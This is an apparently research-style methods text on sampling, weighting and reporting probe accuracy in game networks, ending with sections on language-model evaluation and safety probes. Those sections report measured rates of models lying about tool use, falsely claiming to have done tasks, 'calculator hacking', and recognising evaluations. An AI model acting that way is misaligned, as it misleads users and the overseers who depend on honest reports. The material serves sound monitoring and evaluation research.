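Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Hex network represents bridges in its own games on a 9 × 9 board. The first probe set follows the simplest version of Lovering and colleagues' construction, a two-piece bridge with random enemy pieces. Piece counts are enough to reject this set as a match for real play. Players alternate, so a player with two pieces faces one, two or three enemy pieces. Boards with more enemy pieces are impossible, and the rest can only come from the first five moves. If games last 40 moves, 7.5% of positions have three to five pieces.

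The researcher then builds 2,000 boards with ten randomly placed pieces per side. On half of them, the player of interest has at least one intact bridge. The target distribution consists of the positions after move 20 in 10,000 self-play games with 64 search nodes per move. The boards now match the target positions in number of pieces and in number of legal moves, which in Hex is the number of empty cells. In the invented counts below, the number of bridges does not match.

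| Intact bridges | Constructed boards | Self-play boards | Ratio, play to constructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 (50%) | 60 (0.6%) | 0.012 |
| 1–2 | 750 (37.5%) | 2,440 (24.4%) | 0.65 |
| 3–4 | 220 (11%) | 4,400 (44%) | 4.0 |
| 5 or more | 30 (1.5%) | 3,100 (31%) | 21 |

Balancing the set accounts for part of the difference in the first row, so the researcher runs the classifier test only on boards with a bridge, taking 1,000 from each source and holding out half. The classifier is right on 92% of the 1,000 held-out boards, and 52.6% would have been statistically significant. Judging by the boards it classifies most confidently, it can tell the sources apart because many pieces on the constructed boards stand alone near the corners, while those on the self-play boards form loose chains across the centre.

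The boards without a bridge are a bigger problem. Self-play produced only 60 of them. Of the 1,000 constructed ones, 870 are farther from the nearest self-play board than 99% of fresh self-play boards are. So half of the probe set is made up of boards that the agent almost never meets.

The next step is to score the existing probe on the self-play boards, which a program can label. If the probe does as well there as on the constructed boards, the mismatch did little harm. But the 60 boards without a bridge are too few to measure its accuracy precisely. If the probe is right on 54 of them, its true accuracy on such boards could be from about 80% to 95%.

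A better solution is to ask whether the player has an intact bridge at a particular place, rather than anywhere on the board. A 9 × 9 board has 176 possible places, and by move 20 the player has bridges in about four of them. Every self-play board then supplies examples of places with and without an intact bridge, including places where the opponent has just broken one. The researcher fits new probes on some games and tests them on others. The constructed boards are still useful for testing whether the network can detect a bridge in arrangements of pieces that it would never produce.

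## Stratified sampling, reweighting and reporting

A random sample of positions from real play contains few examples of rare kinds, but adding more of them leaves them overrepresented in the test set. Stratified sampling deals with both problems. The researcher divides the positions from play into groups called strata, draws a chosen number from each, and weights each stratum's score by its share of play.

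### Defining the strata

Phase, concept and difficulty are the obvious criteria for stratifying positions. With three phases, two levels of difficulty, and the concept present or absent, there are 12 strata. Separating positions that contain the concept from those that don't lets the researcher calculate true and false positive rates for each combination of phase and difficulty.

Stratifying by difficulty requires a measure that doesn't depend on whether the probe was right. One option is to use the probability that a small, weak network assigns to the best move, an approach similar to the filter for the Leela puzzles. If the researcher made a "hard" stratum from the positions the probe got wrong, the probe's accuracy on that stratum would be zero by definition.

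Researchers can also define strata by the probe's confidence, which is available before anyone checks the answers. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, 2024) tested image classifiers and generally got more precise estimates when they grouped images by the predicted chance of a correct answer than by visual features. But confidence differs between layers and networks, so a researcher comparing these should define the strata by the board.

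Each position has to belong to exactly one stratum. A program should be able to assign every recorded position to its stratum, because counting the positions in each stratum gives that stratum's share of play.

Move number is worth controlling for in most games. Cao and colleagues call it the strongest nuisance variable in their Othello data. Of the 2,415 games eligible for one of their tests, 1,665 had been altered at the same move number, so they sampled 20 games for each of 25 move numbers.

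### The weighted estimate and its variance

Let W_h be stratum h's share of play, n_h the number of positions sampled from it, and r̄_h the probe's accuracy on them. The estimate for play as a whole is

weighted score = Σ W_h r̄_h,

and its variance is

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h.

S_h² is the variance of the individual results within the stratum. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy in that stratum. The square root of the whole sum is the standard error, the typical size of the error from choosing positions at random. The formula assumes that the positions are independent and that each stratum is much larger than its sample.

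In the invented example below, a chess probe predicts whether the side to move has a passed pawn, and the researcher tests it on 100 positions from each of three phases of the game.

| Stratum | Share of play | Accuracy | Contribution to score | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings and middlegames | 90% | 0.98 | 0.8820 | 0.0001588 |
| Endgames with pieces | 9% | 0.80 | 0.0720 | 0.0000130 |
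| Pawn endgames | 1% | 0.55 | 0.0055 | 0.0000002 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.9595 | 0.0001720 |

The weighted score is 0.960, with a standard error of 0.013. The unweighted mean of the 300 results is 0.777, which would be correct only for an agent that made a third of its moves in pawn endgames.

A simple random sample of 300 positions from play has a slightly smaller standard error for the overall score, 0.011, than the stratified sample. However, it contains only about three pawn endgames, and there is a 5% chance that it contains none. With three positions, the standard error of the accuracy on pawn endgames is 0.29, compared with 0.05 in the stratified sample.

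The shares are also estimates, but measuring them takes little work because the researcher only has to sort positions, not score the probe on them. If the shares in the example came from 10,000 independent positions, their uncertainty would contribute a standard error of about 0.0007, which is negligible next to 0.013.

The same method works for tactical tests. If the researcher replaces r with the value lost by the agent's move, the weighted score becomes the average value lost per move. Multiplying this by the number of moves per game gives the value lost per game.

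### Reweighting published scores

If a paper gives separate scores for each stratum, readers can change the weights. Tang and colleagues measured how often Maia-2 and older models predict the moves of three groups of human players, then gave the three accuracies equal weight in the average. The groups differ greatly in size in the test set, so weighting by size changes the comparison.

| Accuracy of predicted moves | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
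|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 1600 (56,812 positions) | 51.48% | 50.79% | 48.51% | 51.72% |
| Rated 1600–1999 (41,747 positions) | 49.13% | 52.61% | 52.26% | 54.15% |
| Rated 2000 or higher (8,181 positions) | 45.85% | 50.76% | 53.20% | 53.87% |
| Equal weights | 48.82% | 51.39% | 51.32% | 53.25% |
| Weighted by positions | 50.1% | 51.5% | 50.3% | 52.8% |

With each skill group weighted equally, Maia 1900 is 2.5 percentage points more accurate than Maia 1100. Weighting the groups by size reduces the difference to 0.2 points, because over half of the positions come from the weakest group, where Maia 1100 is more accurate. Maia-2 is still the most accurate overall, but its lead over Maia 1500 falls from 1.9 points to 1.3.

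Weighting skill groups equally suits Tang and colleagues' aim of predicting moves well at every skill level. Weighting them by size is better for predicting the move of a randomly chosen player, provided that the test set contains the groups in their usual proportions.

### How many positions from each stratum

Equal allocation takes the same number of positions from each stratum. Proportional allocation samples each stratum according to its share of play. Neyman allocation makes n_h proportional to W_h S_h, so a stratum gets more positions if it is larger or its results vary more. Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for the overall score. The table applies these rules to the passed-pawn example, and the last row reserves 100 positions for pawn endgames before dividing the rest by Neyman's rule.

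| Allocation of 300 positions | Middlegames etc. | Endgames with pieces | Pawn endgames | Standard error, overall | Standard error, pawn endgames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 270 | about 27 | about 3 | 0.0114 | 0.29 |
| Proportional | 270 | 27 | 3 | 0.0107 | 0.29 |
| Neyman | 226 | 65 | 9 | 0.0096 | 0.17 |
| Equal | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0131 | 0.05 |
| 100 reserved, then Neyman | 156 | 44 | 100 | 0.0115 | 0.05 |

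Proportional allocation does slightly better than a simple random sample because the number of positions from each stratum no longer varies by chance. The rule in the last row seems the best choice here because it measures the rare stratum as well as equal allocation does and has almost the same overall standard error as a simple random sample.

Neyman allocation requires the spreads S_h, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. Fogliato and colleagues found that it can do worse than a simple random sample when the estimated spreads are wrong. For example, suppose the researcher first tests ten positions per stratum. At 98% accuracy, the probe has an 82% chance of getting all ten middlegames right. If it does, the estimated spread is zero, and Neyman's rule assigns no more positions to the middlegame stratum, even though it makes up 90% of play. The stratum's estimated accuracy stays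 at 100%, which makes the weighted score about 0.018 too high, and the variance formula wrongly gives the stratum zero variance.

*TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) avoids this by choosing the positions one at a time. Before each choice, it draws a plausible variance for every stratum from the range that the results so far allow. It then samples the stratum where one more position would reduce the overall variance most. A stratum with few results still has a wide range of plausible variances, so the method keeps sampling it.

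On a set of online comments, their method had a mean squared error 7–14% lower than that of equal allocation. Simpler methods that relied on the first estimates could be more than ten times worse when the pilot was small. The gain over equal allocation was modest partly because the five strata were equal in size. It could be larger in games, where strata often differ greatly in size.

Allocation matters most when each result takes a long time to get, as when an expert has to label the position or the agent has to play out the game. If each position in one stratum takes four times as long as in the others, the best allocation halves that stratum's number of positions relative to theirs. When a program can label the concept, the researcher can usually just take more positions from every stratum.

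When labels are expensive, predictions can also supplement them. Fogliato and colleagues' difference estimator averages the predicted accuracy over all positions, then corrects that average with a labelled sample. Suppose the predictions average 0.970 over 100,000 positions. On a random 200 of these with expert labels, the predictions average 0.965, but the true accuracy is 0.955. The predictions are 0.010 too high on the sample, so the estimate is 0.970 − 0.010 = 0.960. With well-calibrated predictions, the estimator was never less precise than the average of the labelled sample alone, but with uncalibrated ones it was sometimes much less precise.

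### Importance weights and effective sample size

Stratified weighting is a special case of importance weighting. In general, each position s has its own weight w(s), the ratio of its frequency in play to its frequency in the probe set. A classifier can estimate this ratio. The score is then Σ w(s) r(s) / Σ w(s). With strata, all positions in a stratum share one weight, which is the stratum's share of play divided by its share of the sample. In the equal allocation above, the weights are 2.7 (0.90/0.333), 0.27, and 0.03 for pawn endgames.

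Uneven weights reduce precision because a few positions dominate the average. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

It equals the number of positions when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. For the 300 positions in the example, it is about 122.

That figure understates the precision here, since a simple random sample would need about 226 positions to reach the same standard error. The formula uses only the weights. *balance* (2023), which describes software for weighting surveys, explains that the formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the example, the probe's results vary least in the stratum with the largest weight, so the average is more precise than the formula suggests.

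Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* that the derivation of effective sample size involves so many assumptions that the result is hard to defend even as an approximation. According to *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), the measure is also unreliable when the weights have a heavy tail, meaning that a few can be extremely large. A sample that misses those few positions can have a high effective sample size and a badly wrong average. A low value is still a useful warning, but the variance formula is better for strata.

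The constructed Hex boards from the previous section show how bad the problem can be. Only 30 of the 2,000 boards (1.5%) had five or more bridges, compared with 31% of the self-play boards. Reweighting the constructed boards to match the self-play distribution of bridge counts would give each of those 30 a weight of about 21 and reduce the effective sample size to about 240. A single wrong answer on one of them would lower the score by one percentage point. Reweighting also works only if random boards with five bridges resemble self-play boards with five bridges. That is doubtful, because the classifier could tell the two sources apart so easily.

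Reweighting cannot correct for a stratum with no samples, because there is nothing to reweight. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates this with the region of a standard normal distribution at least five standard deviations above the mean. Only about three in ten million draws from the full distribution fall in this region. Every draw falls in it if the sampling distribution starts at the region's edge.

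The effective sample size doesn't reveal a missing stratum either, since it depends only on the positions in the sample. If the chess sample had no pawn endgames, rescaling the other weights would give a score of 0.964, with no sign that a stratum was missing. However, the shares of play limit the error. Accuracy on the missing 1% must be between 0 and 1, so the overall score must be between 0.954 and 0.964, apart from sampling error in the other two strata. These limits are narrow enough for most purposes, but accuracy on pawn endgames remains unknown. If the missing stratum made up 30% of play, the limits would be 30 percentage points apart.

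### Moving a balanced probe to the natural base rate

Weighting corrects the score of a finished probe. A probe trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples also needs its output corrected, because it has learned a 50% base rate for the concept.

The correction is simplest in log odds, log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probe's estimated probability that the concept is present. By Bayes' rule, the odds are the product of two factors. One is how much more likely the activations are with the concept than without it, and the other is the base rate in odds form. Only the base rate changes between the balanced set and play, so for a base rate b in play,

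log odds in play = log odds from the balanced probe + log[b / (1 − b)].

If the training set had some other base rate b₀, the researcher also subtracts log[b₀ / (1 − b₀)]. For a logistic probe, the correction changes the constant term but not the weights on the activations.

With a base rate of 1%, the correction is log(1/99), or −4.6. An output of 0.95 becomes 0.16, and the corrected probability passes 50% only when the balanced probe outputs more than 0.99. The table applies this correction to the mate-in-one probe with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, again assuming that its outputs follow bell curves of equal width.

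| At a base rate of 1% | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mates detected | 95% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0.12% |
| Alarms that are true | 16% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 99.5% |
| Macro F1 | 62% | 85% |

Both columns use the same probe and network. The correction doesn't change AUROC because it keeps the positions in the same order. A similar correction might have considerably raised Tang and colleagues' macro F1 scores for rare concepts in Maia-2.

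Even a probe whose probabilities are exactly right for balanced classes needs the correction when the class proportions change. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) gives an example in which one class grows to 80% of the data, so an output of 0.5 for that class should become 0.8. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that the correction may have little effect if the classes are well separated, because most outputs are then already close to 0 or 1.

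Errors in the probe's probabilities can become much larger after the correction. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), an error in log odds stays the same size when the base rate changes, but the error in probability may grow or shrink. Suppose the balanced probe outputs 0.99 where the correct value is 0.95. After a correction to a base rate of 1%, it outputs 0.50 where the correct value is 0.16, so the error grows from 4 percentage points to 34.

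*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often overconfident in this way. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) adds that changing only the constant term isn't enough for overconfident classifiers. The researcher should first calibrate the probe on held-out positions, for example by fitting a factor that multiplies its log odds. McGrath and colleagues' probes may instead be underconfident, because the penalty on their weights pulls the outputs towards 0.5.

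### When positives or negatives look different in play

The log-odds correction assumes that the proportions of positions with and without the concept may differ between the training set and play, but that the distribution of positions within each group is the same. Randomly discarding examples of the more common label satisfies this assumption for the pool the examples came from. A probe trained on a balanced sample of human games can therefore be corrected to the base rate of human games, but not necessarily to that of self-play.

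Constructed negatives can break the assumption. Suppose a Hex probe predicts whether a player has a bridge at a given place, and its negatives are boards with pieces scattered at random. It detects 95% of bridges and gives false alarms on 1% of the negatives. In play, 5% of the places without a bridge had one that the opponent has just broken, and the probe wrongly reports a bridge at 40% of those. Its false positive rate in play is then 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 1%, or about 3%.

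If a player has bridges at four of the 176 possible places, the base rate is 2.3%. The rates from the constructed boards imply that 69% of the probe's alarms in play are true, but the correct figure is 43%. Changing the base rate in the formula does not fix this, because the negatives in play differ from those on the constructed boards.

Researchers seldom have a good reason to construct negatives for a rare concept, because nearly every position in the agent's games is a negative. They can sample as many negatives as they need from those games and construct positives only if they are too scarce.

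The correction also needs the base rate in play, which may be unknown if only experts can label the concept. If the true and false positive rates t and f are the same in play, the share of positions with an alarm, a, gives an estimate:

b = (a − f) / (t − f).

With a true positive rate t of 95%, a false positive rate f of 5% and alarms in 5.9% of positions, the base rate b is 1%. For rare concepts, this estimate is very sensitive to f. If the false positive rate in play were 5.5% instead of 5%, the same alarm rate would imply a base rate of only 0.45%. Having experts label a few hundred random positions is safer, though it still gives only a rough figure for a base rate near 1%.

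### Splitting by game

Near-identical positions from the same game can inflate a probe's score when they appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a probe is 80% accurate on new games and always right on test positions with a close neighbour in the training set. If 12% of test positions have such a neighbour, as estimated earlier for McGrath and colleagues' numerical concepts, the probe's measured accuracy is 82.4%. For a rare, long-lasting concept where 60% of test positions have one, it is 92%. The inflation is therefore largest for the rare concepts that balancing is meant to help.

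To prevent this, the researcher assigns whole games to the training, validation and test sets before drawing any positions. Removing duplicates, as McGrath and colleagues did, isn't enough, because neighbouring positions are not exact duplicates. Two different games can also follow the same opening for 15 moves, so for opening concepts it is better to keep all games with the same opening in the same set.

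A new random seed doesn't guarantee new games. Cao and colleagues streamed their Othello games from a large file through a buffer of 10,000, so every sample came from the first percent or two of the file. A different seed replaced about 80% of the games but drew from the same slice, so they warn that it did not count as an independent replication. When two of their experiments needed separate games, they removed exact matches instead.

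### What many positions from one game are worth

Similar positions also make a test set less informative than its size suggests. The design effect measures the loss. If each game contributes m positions and the probe's results on two positions from the same game have a correlation ρ, then

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1),

and dividing the number of positions by the design effect gives the number of independent positions with the same precision. With 30 positions from each of 1,000 games and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 29 = 15.5. The 30,000 positions are therefore worth about 1,900 independent ones, and the true standard error is almost four times the naive one.

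| Positions from each of 1,000 games | Total positions | Equivalent independent positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,667 |
| 30 | 30,000 | 1,935 |
| All, in very long games | – | at most 2,000 |

After the first few positions per game, adding games helps far more than adding positions from the same games. Extra positions from a game add less information when the probe's results on them are correlated, whether or not the concept's labels are. If a pawn structure lasts for 40 moves but the probe's errors on it are scattered, the extra positions add more information than the constant label would suggest.

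The researcher doesn't have to know ρ. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which for a plain average over n positions are approximately

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_games ( Σ_positions (r − r̄) )² ).

The inner sum adds up the deviations from the mean within one game. If errors are scattered, they partly cancel, but a long run of errors in one game produces a large total. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the naive one. If each passage had the same number of questions, this ratio would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.5, so the value in the example is not extreme.

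This method needs a reasonable number of games. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and says that with 11 to 20, tests designed for a 5% false positive rate have an actual rate of 8–12%. A rare stratum can easily fall below that minimum, since 300 positions of one unusual endgame might come from only a dozen games. The report should therefore give the number of both games and positions in each stratum.

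For more complicated measures, Cao and colleagues used a bootstrap. They repeatedly drew whole games at random with replacement, recalculated the measure each time, and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The same procedure works for a weighted score if one game contributes positions to several strata.

Comparisons between layers or checkpoints should score both probes on the same positions and use the differences. If the two scores each have a standard error of 0.013 and the probes' results on those positions have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 0.013. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.018.

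### An example report

The invented report below uses the passed-pawn probe and the sample of 100 positions per stratum.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concept | The side to move has a passed pawn, as labelled by a program |
| Target distribution | 20,000 self-play games at match settings |
| Training positions | 50,000 from separate self-play games, with balanced labels |
| Test positions | 300 random positions from the target games, 100 per stratum, no two from the same game |
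| Base rate | 14.1% in play, 50% in training, 40% in the test set |
| Correction to the probe | −1.81 in log odds, from 50% to 14.1% |
| Floor | Classifier using only material and move number |

| Stratum | Share of play | Base rate | Missed | False alarms | Floor | Accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings and middlegames | 90% | 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.93–0.99) |
| Endgames with pieces | 9% | 50% | 12 | 8 | 0.66 | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) |
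| Pawn endgames | 1% | 60% | 30 | 15 | 0.62 | 0.55 (0.45–0.64) |
| Weighted by share of play | 100% | 14.1% | | | 0.885 | 0.960 (0.91–0.97) |

Overall, the probe clearly does better than the floor. But in pawn endgames it scores below the floor, with an interval that includes the floor, so there is no evidence that it detects anything beyond what the simple inputs provide. This doesn't show in the weighted score because pawn endgames are so rare.

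The intervals for the strata are Wilson intervals. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, would give the first stratum an interval from 0.95 to above 1. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that formula for samples of fewer than a few hundred. For the weighted score, the researcher multiplied the distance from each stratum's accuracy to its lower limit by the stratum's share, then took the square root of the sum of squares to get the distance from the score to its lower limit. The same calculation with the upper limits gives the distance to the score's upper limit. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the first stratum, so further positions should be sampled from it if the overall score is the main interest.

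Readers can calculate other measures from the numbers of misses and false alarms. When the test set is weighted by share of play, 87% of the probe's alarms are true, compared with 76% without weighting.

Papers should describe the source of their positions in more detail than they usually do. Cao and colleagues disclose that their file of Othello games was in alphabetical order and had been cut off at a size limit, so one of the four equivalent first moves opens only 10.8% of the games instead of 25%. They also measured the chance level instead of assuming it, by having their probe compare two legal moves from the same game. The probe's AUROC was 0.49, with an interval that included the expected 0.5.

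Scores by stratum also remain useful when the agent's opponents change. Against an opponent who exchanges pieces early, the three strata might make up 60%, 30% and 10% of positions. If the positions within each stratum are otherwise similar, a reader can calculate without access to the network that the probe's expected accuracy is 0.883 and the floor is 0.806.

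## Evaluation sets and deployment in language models

For a language model, prompts and conversations take the place of positions, and deployment traffic (the conversations users have with the model) takes the place of the play distribution. Evaluation sets can differ from this traffic as much as a puzzle collection differs from an agent's games.

### Probes for user attributes

In 2024, Chen and colleagues published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, an open-weight model. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on role-played conversations written to reveal these attributes.

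Garg computed a floor for these scores with a classifier whose only input is which short sequences of text occur in a conversation. This classifier is 92% to 98% accurate, and each published accuracy lies within the 95% interval of its floor. A second set of probes, which Chen and colleagues used to steer the model, scored below the floor.

If counting words already gives 95% accuracy, a probe that read a perfect representation could score only five percentage points higher. The probe scores therefore don't show whether the model represents its users' attributes. A better test would use conversations whose wording is less predictive of those attributes. When Garg fitted the text classifier to conversations from GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, which leaves more room for a probe to outperform it.

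Changing the source of the text did settle a similar question about the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. Garg's text classifier is 97% to 99% accurate on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe can hardly do better. But when Garg fitted the classifier to those statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, it was right only 49% of the time. The published probes reached 97%, which wording can't explain.

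### Why a falling score need not mean a worse representation

If a probe for the user's age is much less accurate on real traffic than on role-played conversations, the model may represent age less well in real traffic, or real users may reveal less about their age. Garg separated these explanations in an experiment with data generated from a known formula.

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies of one effect. Each result has a known sampling variance σᵢ², and the true effects vary between studies with a hidden variance τ². The best weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the network has to infer τ² from the spread of the results. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling also used the results.

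Garg then increased the sampling noise, which raised its median share of the total variance from 31% to 71%. The scores below are r² values for the largest network.

| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but so did the best score attainable from the data, so the probe did as well as before relative to what was available. With more sampling noise, the scatter of the results is less informative about τ². The floor also rose slightly, because the weights depend less on τ² when the known variances are large.

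The networks' own predictions still got worse: their error was within 3% of the theoretical minimum on the original data but more than twice the minimum on the noisier data. The stable share of headroom therefore shows that the activations still contain the information, but it doesn't show that the networks use it equally well.

The ceiling is always 1 for rule-based concepts in chess and Othello, but in conversations it can change and is usually unknown. Garg had to set it to 1 for the published language-model probes.

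### Evaluations sampled from production traffic

Developers can sample prompts from their own traffic, much as a researcher samples positions from an agent's games. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. They take conversations from an earlier model's deployment, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A language-model grader then labels the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast rate of that misbehaviour in deployment, and after release the same grader measures the actual rate.

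The study, published in June 2026, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. For comparison, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real user prompts selected because earlier models had misbehaved on them. The table shows results for GPT-5.4.

| Kind of disallowed content | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Production per 100,000 replies |
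|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The failure rate on Challenging Prompts is about 60 times the production rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. For extremism, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts is zero, although GPT-5.4 did produce such content in deployment. So no single correction factor could convert failure rates on the selected prompts into estimates of failure rates in production traffic.

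The Challenging Prompts also did poorly at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Across three releases, 13 of the rates that both methods could predict changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The sampled conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven.

A simpler baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was much harder to beat. Overall, it forecast the rates for GPT-5.4 about as well as sampled traffic did. Sampled traffic did better mainly for the rates that changed substantially. Sampled traffic also beat estimates fitted to the Challenging Prompts for six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes.

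The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used the simulated environment to have GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Similarly, testing a chess engine with the wrong search settings gives misleading results even with a perfect sample of positions.

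Williams and colleagues also ran a test similar to the classifier test for probe sets. They asked GPT-5.2 whether a given conversation was ordinary traffic or an evaluation.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation |
|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional evaluations | 98.9–100% |

The conventional evaluations, such as exam-style questions, were easy to recognise by their format. A language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, a problem that has no clear counterpart in AlphaZero. As with chess positions, an obvious difference in format may not by itself affect the score.

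Selected prompts are useful for repairing a known fault. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI built adversarial evaluations from observed failures and found that better results on them led to safer behaviour in production. A set of prompts like this deliberately overrepresents the fault, as KataGo's extra training positions do, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the fault occurs in production.

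### Probes for rare behaviour

OpenAI's measurements also show that the behaviour a probe would have to detect is rare. Across 20 categories of behaviour, GPT-5.4's rates in production ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. Lying about the use of tools, one of the more common categories, occurred in 207 per 100,000 replies, or about 0.2%.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for false reports by agents, such as claiming to have deleted emails when they had not. The agents worked on simulated office and shopping tasks, under pressures such as conflicting orders or broken tools. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of Gemini's runs. The experiment therefore tests whether transcripts can be classified from another model's activations, not what Gemini represents.

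The probe had an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 runs with a false report and 295 without, but its detection rate at a strict threshold was much less impressive.

| False positive rate per neutral turn | Runs with a false report that the probe detected | Upper limit on precision at a base rate of 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 9% |
| 5% | 100% | 4% |

The last column gives a hypothetical upper limit on precision, using the ChatGPT rate for lying about tools. Precision can't be calculated from the other columns because the false positive rate is measured per turn and the detection rate per whole run. The upper limit assumes that the probe detects every false report, so the actual precision would be lower.

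The difference in units also matters for anyone reviewing whole runs, which averaged 16 turns on the benchmark. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag about 15% of honest runs of that length. The detection rates are uncertain too, since 18.9% is seven runs out of 37, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 34%.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives both error rates per prompt. The probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks, and the work informed the probes that Google DeepMind deployed in Gemini. The benign prompts in the table include samples of real traffic, but in the test set these samples are all coding prompts. The two base rates are assumptions.

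| Classifier | False positives, short benign prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 1.05% | 13.69% | 8% | 0.8% |
| Probe selected for further study | 0.7% | 8.58% | 12% | 1.3% |
| Probe found by automated search | 0.1% | 9.74% | 47% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 0.3% | 8.58% | 23% | 3% |

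The false positive rate largely determines precision here, and a rate this low is hard to measure. One false alarm in 1,000 benign prompts gives a rate of 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.02% to 0.6%. The large difference in precision between the two best probes could therefore shrink considerably with more data.

The false positive rate also depends on the mix of benign prompts. The selected probe's rate was 6.71% on legitimate cybersecurity questions, nearly ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. If such questions made up 5% of benign traffic, the overall rate would be 1.0%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall from 12% to 8%. A service for security professionals would have many more false alarms than a general chatbot with the same probe.

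Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks when choosing their thresholds. They also found that sending only the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the error bars were wide.

Prompt length had a much larger effect than any of these differences. The averaging linear probe missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones. The selected probe, which averages over short windows and takes the highest result, missed only 3.03% in long prompts, although it was also trained only on short ones. If the test set had contained only short prompts, the difference between the two probes would have looked modest.

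### Where the comparison with games breaks down

A program can label an Othello board from the rules without error and with very little computation. The studies above use language models to grade conversations, and even a very accurate grader can make too many errors to measure a rare behaviour. A false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce about ten false labels per 100,000 replies, more than twice the measured rate for extremism. OpenAI's comparison of forecasts with production can't reveal such errors, because the same grader measured both. Some cases also have no clear answer. In *AgentDecept*, the grader reached no decisive verdict on 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

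Traffic is also private. Anyone can generate self-play games with a public engine, but outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's conversations. Even Williams and colleagues used only a subset that excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested public conversations as a substitute for production data. They had recent OpenAI models answer about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. Of the predicted misbehaviour rates, 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. This accuracy is enough to distinguish common failures from very rare ones, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last. The errors were about 37 times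 larger for the six categories most closely related to tools and longer tasks, which are scarce in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

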